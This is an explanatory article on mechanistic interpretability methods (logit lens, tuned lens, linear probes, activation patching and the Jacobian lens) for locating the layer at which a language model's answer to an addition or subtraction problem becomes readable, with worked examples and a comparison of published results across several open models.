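# Finding the layer at which a language model's numerical answer appears, and testing whether it is computed there

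## Background: how a language model produces a number

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next unit of text, and a program then picks one unit, appends it and runs the network again. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers, often a few dozen. When such a model completes "143 + 81 =" directly with "224", it uses no calculator and writes no intermediate steps, so any arithmetic takes place inside the layers, in long lists of unlabeled numbers.

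Researchers can record these lists at every layer of any model whose weights are public, and overwrite them while the model runs. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's output from its internal parts. Here the aim is to find where in the stack of layers "224" comes from. Arithmetic suits this work because nobody disputes the right answer and researchers can generate thousands of problems that differ in one number.

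### One prompt through the network

The example shortens a prompt from *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026), which studied GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary. Leaving spaces aside, the tokens in this prompt are "143", "+", "81" and "=". The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) examined the largest version of GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers each.

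From here on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a_t^{(l)}$ is the output of attention and $m_t^{(l)}$ the output of the MLP. Attention computes its output from the residual streams at position $t$ and at earlier positions, so it is the only part that moves information between tokens. The MLP works on position $t$ alone. In the standard design the MLP reads the vector after attention has added to it. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters that appears in many arithmetic studies, both parts read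 the same vector and add to it side by side.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector after the last layer is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "143" holds no information about 81 at any layer. Information about both operands, the numbers that the problem combines, is first available at "81" and then again at "=", so the sum could form at either position.

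After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model does this at every position, but the answer depends on the prediction at the final position, the "=" just before the answer. If "224" has the highest logit there, it is the model's most likely next token.

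### How numbers become tokens

The description above assumes that 224 is a single token, but in many models it isn't. The ranges below come from Baeumel and colleagues for GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX-20B, and from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) for GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1. The model families listed as tokenising each digit separately come from a survey of tokenisers in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026).

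| Model | Integers with a token of their own | Tokens in the answer 224 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 to 361 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL, GPT-NeoX-20B | at least 0 to 520 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 to 557 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 999 | 1 |
| Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen 2.5 | 0 to 9 | 3 |

Like the newer Llama models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

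A model with single-digit tokens reads the example, "143+81=", as seven tokens and needs three runs to answer it. The first run produces "2", which is appended to the prompt. The second run produces another "2", and the third produces "4". The model writes the most significant digit first, whereas a person adding on paper starts from the units. The hundreds column contains only the 1 of 143, but the right first digit is 2 because 4 + 8 in the tens column makes 12 and carries one. The model must take account of that carry before it has written the tens digit.

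*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that such models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so looking one column ahead is enough to establish that there is a carry into the hundreds. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry into the hundreds depends on whether the units carry (they do, and the answer is 402). A model with a lookahead of one column would have to guess the first digit. On purpose-built sets of 100 problems each, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B made their first-digit errors mainly where the tens digits added up to 9, with or without a carry from the units.

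The match in overall accuracy is weaker support than it looks, because the paper's expected 97.4% for the first digit treats the nineteen possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9, so with evenly drawn digits the rule should score about 95%. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, which suggests that it makes at least some use of the units column.

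Tokenisation also affects which digits probes, separate classifiers trained to predict a chosen quantity from a layer's state, can recover from a model. Baeumel and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, varying the input and output tokenisation separately, and then trained probes on the residual stream at "=". The models output the units digit first, which removed the need to compute carries in advance. When they output one digit at a time, the probes could recover only the next digit, and accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. When they output the whole number as one token, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. Input tokenisation made little difference.

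With the digits in their usual order, later digits became partly readable in the digit-by-digit models too. In those that also read their input digit by digit, the last-layer probe's accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29, where guessing gives 0.10. In those that read whole numbers, it rose from 0.12 to 0.69. These networks are tiny, but the probes in *The Lookahead Limitation* show a similar split in full-sized models. When the first digit is being written, all three digits are readable in Llama-3-8B, but the units digit is barely readable in Mistral and Gemma. A digit-by-digit model may therefore not yet need to hold the complete answer at "=", so a search for it there may not find it.

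A model may calculate the digits of an answer separately even when it writes the answer as one token. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B that each affect mainly one digit of the answer. In their example, the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578. Copying in the activity of the group for the units digit from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 changes the answer to 573, even though the model writes each of these numbers as one token.

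Readers of papers on numerical reasoning usually can't tell how the models split numbers into tokens. Of 120 recent papers in the tokenisation survey, 11 stated this, and 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

### Reading a state and changing it

Decoding means reading an internal state without altering it. The simplest method is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows the token the model would produce if it stopped there. This works because layers only add to the residual stream, so an intermediate state tends to have roughly the same format as the final one. In GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and by the middle layers the eventual prediction was often among the top candidates.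 nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only part of what the model is doing. A later method, the tuned lens, applies a small learned correction at each layer before decoding. Researchers also use probes, which can look for quantities other than the next token.

Intervention means changing a model's internal state and observing the output. The main method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "143 + 81 =" and stores its internal states, then runs it on a second prompt, such as "143 + 52 =", and replaces one state with the stored version. If the answer moves from 195 towards 224, the replaced state carries information that affects the answer. If the answer doesn't change, that state either lacks the information or has no influence on the result. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *PatchLens* that reading a state shows what a model represents, while changing it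 shows what the model uses. Stolfo and colleagues applied intervention to arithmetic in 2023. To their knowledge, this was the first attempt to connect mechanistic interpretability with mathematical reasoning in transformer language models.

### Three ways an answer can surface at layer 28

Suppose a researcher applies the logit lens at the "=" of a model with 40 layers. Up to layer 27, the top token is a line break or some unrelated number. At layer 28 it becomes "224" and stays so through the last layer, which makes layer 28 the emergence layer by that criterion. At least three different processes in the model would produce this same pattern, so it doesn't establish that layer 28 computed the sum. A recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), makes this kind of inference about facts, saying that if "Paris" jumps from rank 100 to rank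 1 at layer 14, this suggests that the parts of layer 14 are responsible for retrieving it.

The model may calculate the answer at layer 28. In that case, attention in earlier layers has brought 143 and 81 to the final position, and the layer 28 MLP combines them. The sum does not exist anywhere in the network before that. Stolfo and colleagues give a roughly similar account of GPT-J, in which attention carries the operands to the last token and MLPs around layer 20 add information about the result.

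Or the model may have calculated the answer earlier and only translated it at layer 28. The sum would then be present at "=" from, say, layer 18, but in a form that the unembedding doesn't map to the token "224". The 2020 post describes a hypothetical network that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. The lens would show gibberish even though no information was lost. Real models have a milder form of this problem. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the logit lens shows nothing interpretable before layer 21, but the learned correction does.

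Kantamneni and Tegmark find that GPT-J represents a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On their account, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. If so, the sum is present for some layers before its representation resembles a token. Stolfo and colleagues studied the same model, so a difference between models can't explain why the two papers disagree about what the MLPs around layer 20 do.

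The last possibility is that the model computes the sum at another position and copies it to "=". The vector at "81" has access to both operands, so the model could compute "224" there, and attention at layer 28 could copy it to "=". Transformers do hold useful numbers at unexpected positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek V3 had to add two numbers with a row of meaningless dots before the answer, and the logit lens showed the two numbers at the positions of the dots. For ordinary sums, the evidence so far suggests that the model computes the answer at the last position. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) restricted Llama-3-8B so that only the last position could gather information from the others and combine it, and the model still solved nearly all the A + B + C problems that it could solve unrestricted.

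More decoding narrows the choice but cannot settle it. A researcher can decode twice within layer 28, once after attention and once after the MLP. If "224" appears only after the MLP, then attention did not deliver it in readable form at that layer, but may have delivered it a few layers earlier in a form that the MLP then translated. Decoding the position of "81" is also inconclusive. If the sum doesn't appear there, it may be absent or the lens may be unable to read it. Finding the sum there doesn't show that the final position uses it.

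A probe can learn to read the sum in whatever form it takes, but the vector also contains both operands, so a probe with enough capacity can do the addition itself. Something similar seems to have happened in the tokenisation experiment. A probe with a hidden layer detected later digits at intermediate layers of one group of models, but a linear probe did not, and the signal was gone by the last layer. Baeumel and colleagues attribute the signal to the probe partly solving the task.

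Interventions can distinguish these histories because the same change should have a different effect under each. If attention delivers the sum from "81" at layer 28, blocking that route at that layer should destroy the answer; if the sum is already at "=", blocking it should do little. Calculation is harder to distinguish from translation, because replacing the whole vector at "=" before layer 28 changes the answer in both cases. The replacement contains the other prompt's operands and any sum already computed from them. The researcher needs pairs of prompts that separate the operands from the sum, such as "143 + 81 =" and "130 + 94 =", which have different operands but the same sum.

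## Choosing the prompts and decoding the answer at each layer

Before testing whether layer 28 computes an answer, a researcher has to establish that the answer emerges there. This requires a set of prompts, a way to decode the residual stream, and a rule for when the answer counts as emerged. Each of these choices can change which layer is identified, so two papers can report different layers for the same model without contradicting each other.

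### Choosing the prompts

The model must be able to solve the problems. If its final prediction is wrong, the right answer never settles in first place and so has no emergence layer. Baeumel and colleagues ran the same problems through GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX-20B, and based their main analysis on GPT-NeoX-20B because GPT-2 XL can't do simple arithmetic. With a capable model, it is simplest to keep only the prompts it answers correctly. This removes the harder problems, which the model may process differently across its layers, so a paper should also give the accuracy before filtering. A comparison of two models should use problems that both solve.

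One-token answers are the easiest to study because there is only one logit to follow, so Baeumel and colleagues kept every operand and result at or below 520. They wrote all 500 problems in each dataset in the same form, "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". It also helps if the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, because a "224" decoded at a middle layer for 224 + 0 may only be the operand.

If the model writes one digit per token, each digit needs its own search at the position just before it, so an answer such as 578 has three emergence layers instead of one. Answers that repeat a digit, such as 224, are a poor choice here because after the first "2" the model could rank "2" highly just by copying it. The first token can't stand in for the whole answer either, because 578 shares its first token, "5", with every other number that starts with 5. Scoring by first token is reasonable for names.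 *Silent Dissent* (2026), which tracks names such as those of people and places inside language models, scores each name by the best-ranked first token of any of its words.

The template needs to stay fixed, including its spaces. GPT-2's tokeniser attaches a space to the number that follows it, so the token to look for after "=" may be " 224", which is a different token from "224". If the prompt already ends in a space, the model has to continue from a split that is rare in its training data. Llama 3's tokeniser never joins a space to a number. In text written as "= 224", the space is a separate token, so the model may well predict the space at "=" and the number one position later. A researcher who decodes at "=" would then wrongly conclude that the answer never appears. Printing the token IDs of a few complete examples, prompt and answer together, is enough to catch this problem.

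The position to read is the last token before the answer. In a bare prompt this is "=" or the space after it. A chat model usually receives the problem inside a template that adds several tokens after "=", so the last position is a marker that opens the model's turn.

The prompts also determine chance accuracy, which can be well above 10% for a single digit of a product because those digits are far from uniform. If both operands end in a random digit, there are 100 equally likely pairs of last digits. Of these, 27 give a product ending in 0, 12 give each of 2, 4, 6 and 8, 9 give 5, and only 4 give each of 1, 3, 7 and 9. A classifier that always answers 0 is therefore right 27% of the time. First digits are uneven as well, since about a quarter of the products of two two-digit numbers start with 1. The last digit of a sum, however, is uniform if the operands' last digits are.

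Whole-number tokens need a different baseline, because a decoding method may rank some tokens highly whatever the problem is. If "100" ranks high at layer 12 on every prompt, its high rank there on 43 + 57 is not evidence that the answer has appeared. The baseline for each answer should therefore be its rank at the same layer on prompts with other answers, and only an improvement over that rank should count as evidence.

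### The logit lens and the final normalisation

Written as a formula, the logit lens reading at the final position after layer $l$ is

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the final normalisation. Kongmanee (2025) uses the same formula in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* to follow GPT-2's predictions through its layers.

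It's easy to leave out the normalisation, since the formula still runs and still produces tokens. The common form in recent models, RMSNorm, does two things:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain from the list $\gamma$. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates at the start and adds a learned constant to each one at the end.

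Leaving out the division changes the probabilities but not the ranking, because it multiplies all the logits by the same positive number. If two tokens are the only candidates, logits of 2 and 1 give them probabilities of 73% and 27%, while logits of 20 and 10 give the first more than 99.99%. The residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so without the division the answer's probability would tend to rise with depth even if the vector kept the same direction. A researcher who used a probability threshold could mistake this rise for the answer appearing.

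Leaving out the gains can also change the ranking. For example, if the vector (3, 2) holds the logits for tokens A and B, A ranks first without gains. Gains of 0.5 and 2 change the logits to 1.5 and 4 before the shared division, so B ranks first.

A simple test for such mistakes is to check that the lens reproduces the model's actual output at the last layer. Some software libraries return the last layer's vector after normalisation but the other layers' vectors before it, so code that treats every layer alike normalises the last one twice. The test also catches this error.

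Even a correct implementation of the logit lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same format as the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises the evidence against this from the original work on the tuned lens. The statistics of the residual stream differ more between layers that are further apart, and readouts from early layers are unreliable and biased towards certain tokens. On some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the logit lens fails entirely. If an answer appears only near the last layer of an unfamiliar model, the lens may be at fault, so it makes sense to test it on ordinary text first.

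Although the logit lens is simple, a successful reading is informative because the lens has no trained parts and so cannot learn to solve the problem. Kongmanee points out that good performance at a layer means the layer encodes the answer along a direction the model uses for output.

### Trained readouts and what they can add

The tuned lens inserts an affine map before the normalisation, with a separate map for each layer:

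$$q^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\big)$$

An affine map multiplies the vector by a matrix, $A_l$, and adds a fixed vector, $b_l$, known as the bias. Training adjusts both to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q^{(l)}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q^{(l)}) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q^{(l)}(v)}$$

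The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The target is the model's own final prediction, right or wrong, so training needs no labels. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses a typical procedure in its study of yes/no questions. Each map starts as the identity, which makes it a logit lens, and is trained on one set of prompts and then tested on 100 others. The tuned lens made little difference to the study's results, though the comparison used one random seed and only some of the layers.

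*Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, an explainer from Oliver's Notes, is not quite right that an affine map cannot produce a prediction the layer does not contain, because the map's bias is the same for every prompt and so does not come from the layer's state. Researchers at Anthropic tested a tuned lens on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that its matrix was effectively the identity in roughly the first third of the layers. With the bias removed, its readouts there were almost the same as the logit lens's, so its better predictions at those layers came entirely from the constant guess that the bias adds.

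A constant guess cannot produce "224" for one prompt and "195" for the next, but it can produce a line break, or a common number if the training prompts were full of arithmetic with a narrow range of answers. The training text therefore matters, as does the baseline, which is how the answer ranks on prompts with other answers.

A linear probe goes further in the same direction. It discards the unembedding and learns its own weights for each label:

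$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_s\,(w_s \cdot h^{(l)} + c_s)$$

The labels for a linear probe can be anything the researcher knows about the prompt, such as the sum, its last digit, or whether there is a carry. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan combines linear probes with the logit lens to decode individual column sums and carries at middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

However, a linear probe can add. Suppose that the vector at "=" contains the first operand $a$ along one direction and the second operand $b$ along another, and that nothing in the model has combined them. The probe can learn to give every candidate answer $s$ the score

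$$s(a+b) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

For any given candidate $s$, this score is a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ plus a constant, so a linear probe can compute it. The score is highest when $s$ equals $a+b$. If the vector encodes 143 and 81 precisely enough, the probe outputs 224, and the addition happens only in the probe.

The last digit is a stricter test. When both operands end in 0 or 5, their sum ends in 0 if the last digits match and in 5 if they differ. If one part of the vector depends only on $a$ and the rest only on $b$, no linear probe with one output per digit can get all four cases right, because the weight it gives one operand's last digit cannot depend on the other operand. Near-perfect accuracy on the last digit of a sum is therefore evidence that the model has combined the operands somewhere, though not necessarily in the probed layer.

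For other targets, high confidence at an early layer is suspect. A linear probe for Qwen 2.5 7B's final output digit was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20, according to the discussion of *Trying to use NLAs to find out how Qwen 2.5 7B does*, a post on how that model multiplies. The Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson doubts that the model has done any active computation by layer 5, and suspects that the probe reads information that attention has "spilled over" to that position.

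A few controls show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe. The test set should contain operand pairs that were not in the training set, because the probe can memorise the pairs it was trained on. A second probe, trained on randomly shuffled labels, shows how accurate a probe can be when there is nothing to learn. For arithmetic, the same probe can also be trained at the first operand, to measure the accuracy it can achieve from one operand and the overall distribution of answers.

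### What a single component contributes to the answer

Decoding the running vector shows what has accumulated so far but not how much each layer contributed, so a sudden change in the top token can be misleading. Suppose that after layer 24 a line break leads "224" by 3 logits, and that layers 25 to 28 each shift the balance by 1 logit towards "224". The two are tied after layer 27, and "224" becomes the top token after layer 28. In the logit lens, the answer first appears at layer 28, even though all four layers contributed equally.

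To find the contributions, a researcher can project each component's output onto the answer's direction separately. Because layers only add to the residual stream and the unembedding is linear, the answer's logit splits into one term for each attention and MLP part, plus one for the starting vector. For a component with output $c$, a model with RMSNorm and an answer token with row $u$ in the unembedding matrix, the term is

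$$\frac{u \cdot (\gamma \odot c)}{\mathrm{rms}(h^{(L)})}$$

where $h^{(L)}$ is the complete vector after the last layer. The denominator has to come from this complete vector. If the researcher normalises each component's output by its own size, a tiny output looks as important as a large one and the terms no longer add up to the logit. LayerNorm requires two adjustments: the mean must come off each component's output first, and the learned constants form a separate term. Researchers usually call this method direct logit attribution.

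The split is exact for a one-token answer, apart from rounding. *Surrogate Fidelity* used one-token labels for this reason, and notes that the projection becomes an approximation once a score combines several tokens.

A component can add a lot to the logit of "224" without helping the model much to get the sum right. If the MLP in layer 28 adds 6.0 to the logit of "224" and 5.8 to that of every other number, it mostly promotes numbers in general. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the MLP favors "224" over other numbers by only 0.2. Results are therefore easier to interpret if they give the answer's logit minus that of a specific competitor, such as another plausible sum.

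Direct attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the answer. For example, attention in layer 15 may move the second operand to the "=" position, and the model could not answer without it. But if the operand's vector is orthogonal to the direction for "224", that attention step has a direct contribution of zero, and the method attributes the answer to the later MLP that used the operand. Direct attribution can therefore identify the components that write the answer into the output format, but not the ones that supplied the information.

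### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the newest of these readouts, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens replaces the tuned lens's learned correction with a measured one. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when a researcher slightly increases one number in the vector at layer $l$.

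The sensitivities differ from prompt to prompt, so the method averages them over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, over all positions $t$ in a sample, and over the final vectors at that position and all later ones:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right]$$

The readout is then $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h^{(l)}))$. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the hypothetical network that only rotates its vectors from layer to layer, $J_l$ would equal the combined rotation of the remaining layers, and the J-lens would correctly decode vectors that the logit lens decodes as gibberish.

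The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from the current state, and it can use any correlation to do so. The J-lens instead measures what a small push in a given direction would make the model more likely to produce. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested and published, argues that this keeps out the results of later processing, because the push is too small to trigger the further computation that a full-sized change would.

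Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards and rarely gave "Mars". The logit lens produced word fragments before 58% depth, then "Mars" and "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, one of them on the order of arithmetic operations, the J-lens found the concept most reliably and the tuned lens least. The tuned lens may therefore place the emergence layer too early, because it outputs its best forecast of the answer before the model has worked it out.

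Gurnee and colleagues also measured how closely each lens matches the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as a strength, since they want to see intermediate steps rather than forecasts of the next token. But the J-lens is a doubtful choice for studying when "224" becomes the predicted token at "=", because that is a question about next-token prediction.

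Averaging over later positions contributes to this. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that J-lens variants restricted to the current token only slightly outperform the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts, so most of the advantage comes from including future tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that this averaging favours features that stay stable from one token to the next, and tests this on several open models. An answer needed only for the next token may not be stable in this way.

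Replications on small models have gone badly. In one attempt, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the small model's J-lens on 150 text samples instead of 30 didn't change the outcome. The original paper also ranked the J-lens last on this kind of test, so the results conflict less than they seem to. But the logit lens also did better on tokens one to five places further ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage, and this is harder to reconcile with the paper. However, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the attempt didn't test the recovery of intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and leave open how their results carry over to smaller ones.

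*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis, finds the same weakness in GPT-2 medium and proposes a cause. Some directions in the fitted matrix have about ten times the gain of the ordinary residual path, and they favour grammar and punctuation over content. Replacing $J_l$ with $J_l + \lambda I$ improved the match with the model's next token at all layers, and at layer 12 the score rose to 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens. Most of that improvement is unsurprising, because the J-lens approaches the logit lens as $\lambda$ grows. Only the lead at layer 12 suggests that the Jacobian adds something, but that lead is small and was measured on one metric in one small model, and some of the tests used just 32 samples.

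The method held up better on a larger model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that several of the experiments replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on only 25 text samples. So the evidence favours the J-lens for finding unspoken intermediate steps in large models, but not for finding the layer where the final answer appears, particularly in the older and smaller models that many arithmetic studies use.

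Numbers are harder to decode because the J-lens has one direction for each token. In a model with single-digit tokens, the lens has no direction for 22, even if the model represents 22 as a single quantity. Gurnee and colleagues also found a problem with number words when they exchanged one concept's direction for another's and checked whether the answer changed to match. The exchange worked least well for number words, out of four categories. They suggest that the model's working representation of small integers may not line up with the directions for the corresponding tokens.

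Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* collection offers ready-made lenses for a number of open models. The lens should be fitted to the exact model being studied. *Silent Dissent* fitted a new one for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, using 100 text samples, because the available lens came from the base model. Fitting a lens for GPT-2 medium on 100 samples takes about 40 minutes on a single modest graphics processor, according to *Anthropic's J-Lens*. Even with a matching lens, roughly the first third of the layers will probably be unreadable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, puts the informative range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

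### Deciding when the answer has emerged

After taking a reading at every layer, the researcher still needs a criterion for deciding at which layer the answer appears. The table gives invented readings for the answer "224" in a six-layer model.

| Layer | Rank among all tokens | Rank among number tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 60 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 40 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 22% |
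| 4 | 3 | 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 93% |

Four reasonable criteria for when the answer emerges give four different layers in the same run. Among numbers alone, the answer already ranks first at layer 2, where the 39 tokens ahead of it are words, line breaks and punctuation. Among all tokens, it first reaches rank 1 at layer 3, loses it at layer 4, and holds it from layer 5 onward. Its probability first exceeds 50% at layer 6.

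Using the first layer at rank 1 is most prone to accidental results, since a single stray reading is enough. Requiring the answer to stay at rank 1 through the last layer avoids this, and it always gives a result for a correctly answered prompt because the answer ranks first after the last layer. But a brief interruption can delay the emergence layer. In the example, two unrelated tokens outrank the answer at layer 4 only, which moves the emergence layer two layers later.

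Kongmanee records the layer at which the correct answer first ranks first and the layer from which it stays there, and measures the gap between them. In a task where one of several documents contained the information needed, the gap was widest on average when that document was in the middle of the prompt. The correct answer first ranked first at about the same depth as when the document was elsewhere, but took more layers to settle there. Both layers are needed to show that the delay came after the answer first ranked first.

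Interruptions are more frequent if the researcher decodes twice per layer. Baeumel and colleagues did this in GPT-NeoX-20B, and after the attention step of layer 37 the lens gave "+" an average probability of 0.99 on the larger addition problems. No answer can rank first at that point, even if it did earlier. The criterion should therefore use readings from the same point in each layer, normally after the MLP.

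A probability threshold ignores weak leads, such as the 22% at layer 3, but the choice of 50% is arbitrary. In the example, the emergence layer would be 3 with a threshold of 20% and 5 with a threshold of 40%. Probabilities also depend more on the decoding method than ranks do, as the effect of leaving out the normalisation shows, so thresholds from the logit lens and the tuned lens aren't comparable.

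Ranking the answer among numbers only shows which number the model scores highest, even when a token that isn't a number scores higher. This can be more relevant for arithmetic, since a line break in first place gives little information about the sum. However, it also makes accidental success much more likely. An unrelated answer will rarely rank first by luck in a full vocabulary, but among ten digits it has a 10% chance at each layer if the readings are random. If the layers were also independent, the right digit would rank first in at least one of 32 layers 97% of the time. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but the first layer at which the answer ranks first is still close to meaningless with so few candidates. For digits, the criterion should require the answer to stay in first place across layers, and the researcher should compare the result with the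 baseline for that digit.

Summarizing many prompts with a single number can also mislead. If the answer ranks first on nine prompts and 5,001st on the tenth, the mean rank is 501, which describes none of them, and the median is 1, which hides the exception. Plotting the share of prompts that meet the criterion at each layer shows both the majority and the exception, as well as whether answers emerge at the same layer or at different layers for different problems. The axis label needs to include the layer numbering convention, because some papers start from 0, others start from 1, and Gurnee and colleagues use percentages of depth. In a model with 40 layers, "layer 28" can therefore refer to three different places.

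## At which layers the answers to addition and subtraction become readable

Four studies, two of them already mentioned, report the layers at which arithmetic answers become readable. Baeumel and colleagues used the logit lens on GPT-NeoX-20B, and Yan combined it with linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, applied both methods to much longer sums in Qwen3-4B. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, mainly to detect wrong answers. The models have between 26 and 44 layers, so the table also gives each layer as a share of the model's depth.

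| Study and model | What becomes readable | Method | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baeumel and colleagues, GPT-NeoX-20B, 44 layers | Small sums: appear, then lead | Logit lens | 26, then 32–34 | 59%, then 73–77% |
| | Large sums: appear, then lead | Logit lens | 35–40, then 44 | 80–91%, then 100% |
| | Small differences: appear | Logit lens | 25–30 | 57–68% |
| | Large differences: appear | Logit lens | 35–38 | 80–86% |
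| Yan, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 32 layers | Which of ten neighbouring sums | Linear probe | 19 | 59% |
| | Sum ranks first | Logit lens | 23–32 | 72–100% |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | Next digit of the sum | Linear probe | 24 | 67% |
| | Next digit of the sum | Logit lens | 30 | 83% |
| Sun and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | First digit of the sum | Several probes | Last 4–5 layers | From about 85% |

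In all of these models, the answer becomes the logit lens's top prediction no earlier than about 70% of the way through the layers. Probes in Llama and Qwen can predict the answer several layers earlier, but it is less clear what information they use.

### Small and large problems in GPT-NeoX-20B

Baeumel and colleagues built four sets of 500 problems, one each for small additions, large additions, small subtractions and large subtractions. No operand or result exceeds 99 in the small sets or 520 in the large ones. GPT-NeoX-20B solves 97% of the small additions and 79% of the large ones, and 100% of the small subtractions and 95% of the large ones.

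Numbers as a group start to gain probability around layer 9 (20% of depth), and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may begin to recognise the task there. Their results for GPT-2 XL give a reason to doubt this, because the lens shows numbers from that model's first layer, before it could have worked out what the prompt asks for. GPT-2 XL also solves at most 8% of the problems in any set. A prompt such as "306 + 136 =" already contains two numbers, and a shallow tendency to continue with another number would look the same as task recognition in the lens.

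The right number appears much later. Small sums start to rise in the ranking at layer 26 and hold first place from layers 32 to 34. Large sums rise between layers 35 and 40, but the top token after the MLP isn't a number until the last layer. For large subtractions, numbers start to take first place at layer 36. The rough size of a large sum also becomes readable before its exact value. At layer 28, the numbers the lens ranks highest after attention move noticeably closer to the right answer.

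The answers to large problems become readable roughly nine layers later than the answers to small ones. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for them, but there are simpler explanations to rule out first. One is that the curves average over all 500 problems, including the roughly 105 large additions that the model gets wrong. The right answer never settles in first place on those, which makes the average look later. Subtraction is a cleaner comparison because the model solves nearly all the problems in both sets. The gap there is just as wide, so errors can't explain most of it.

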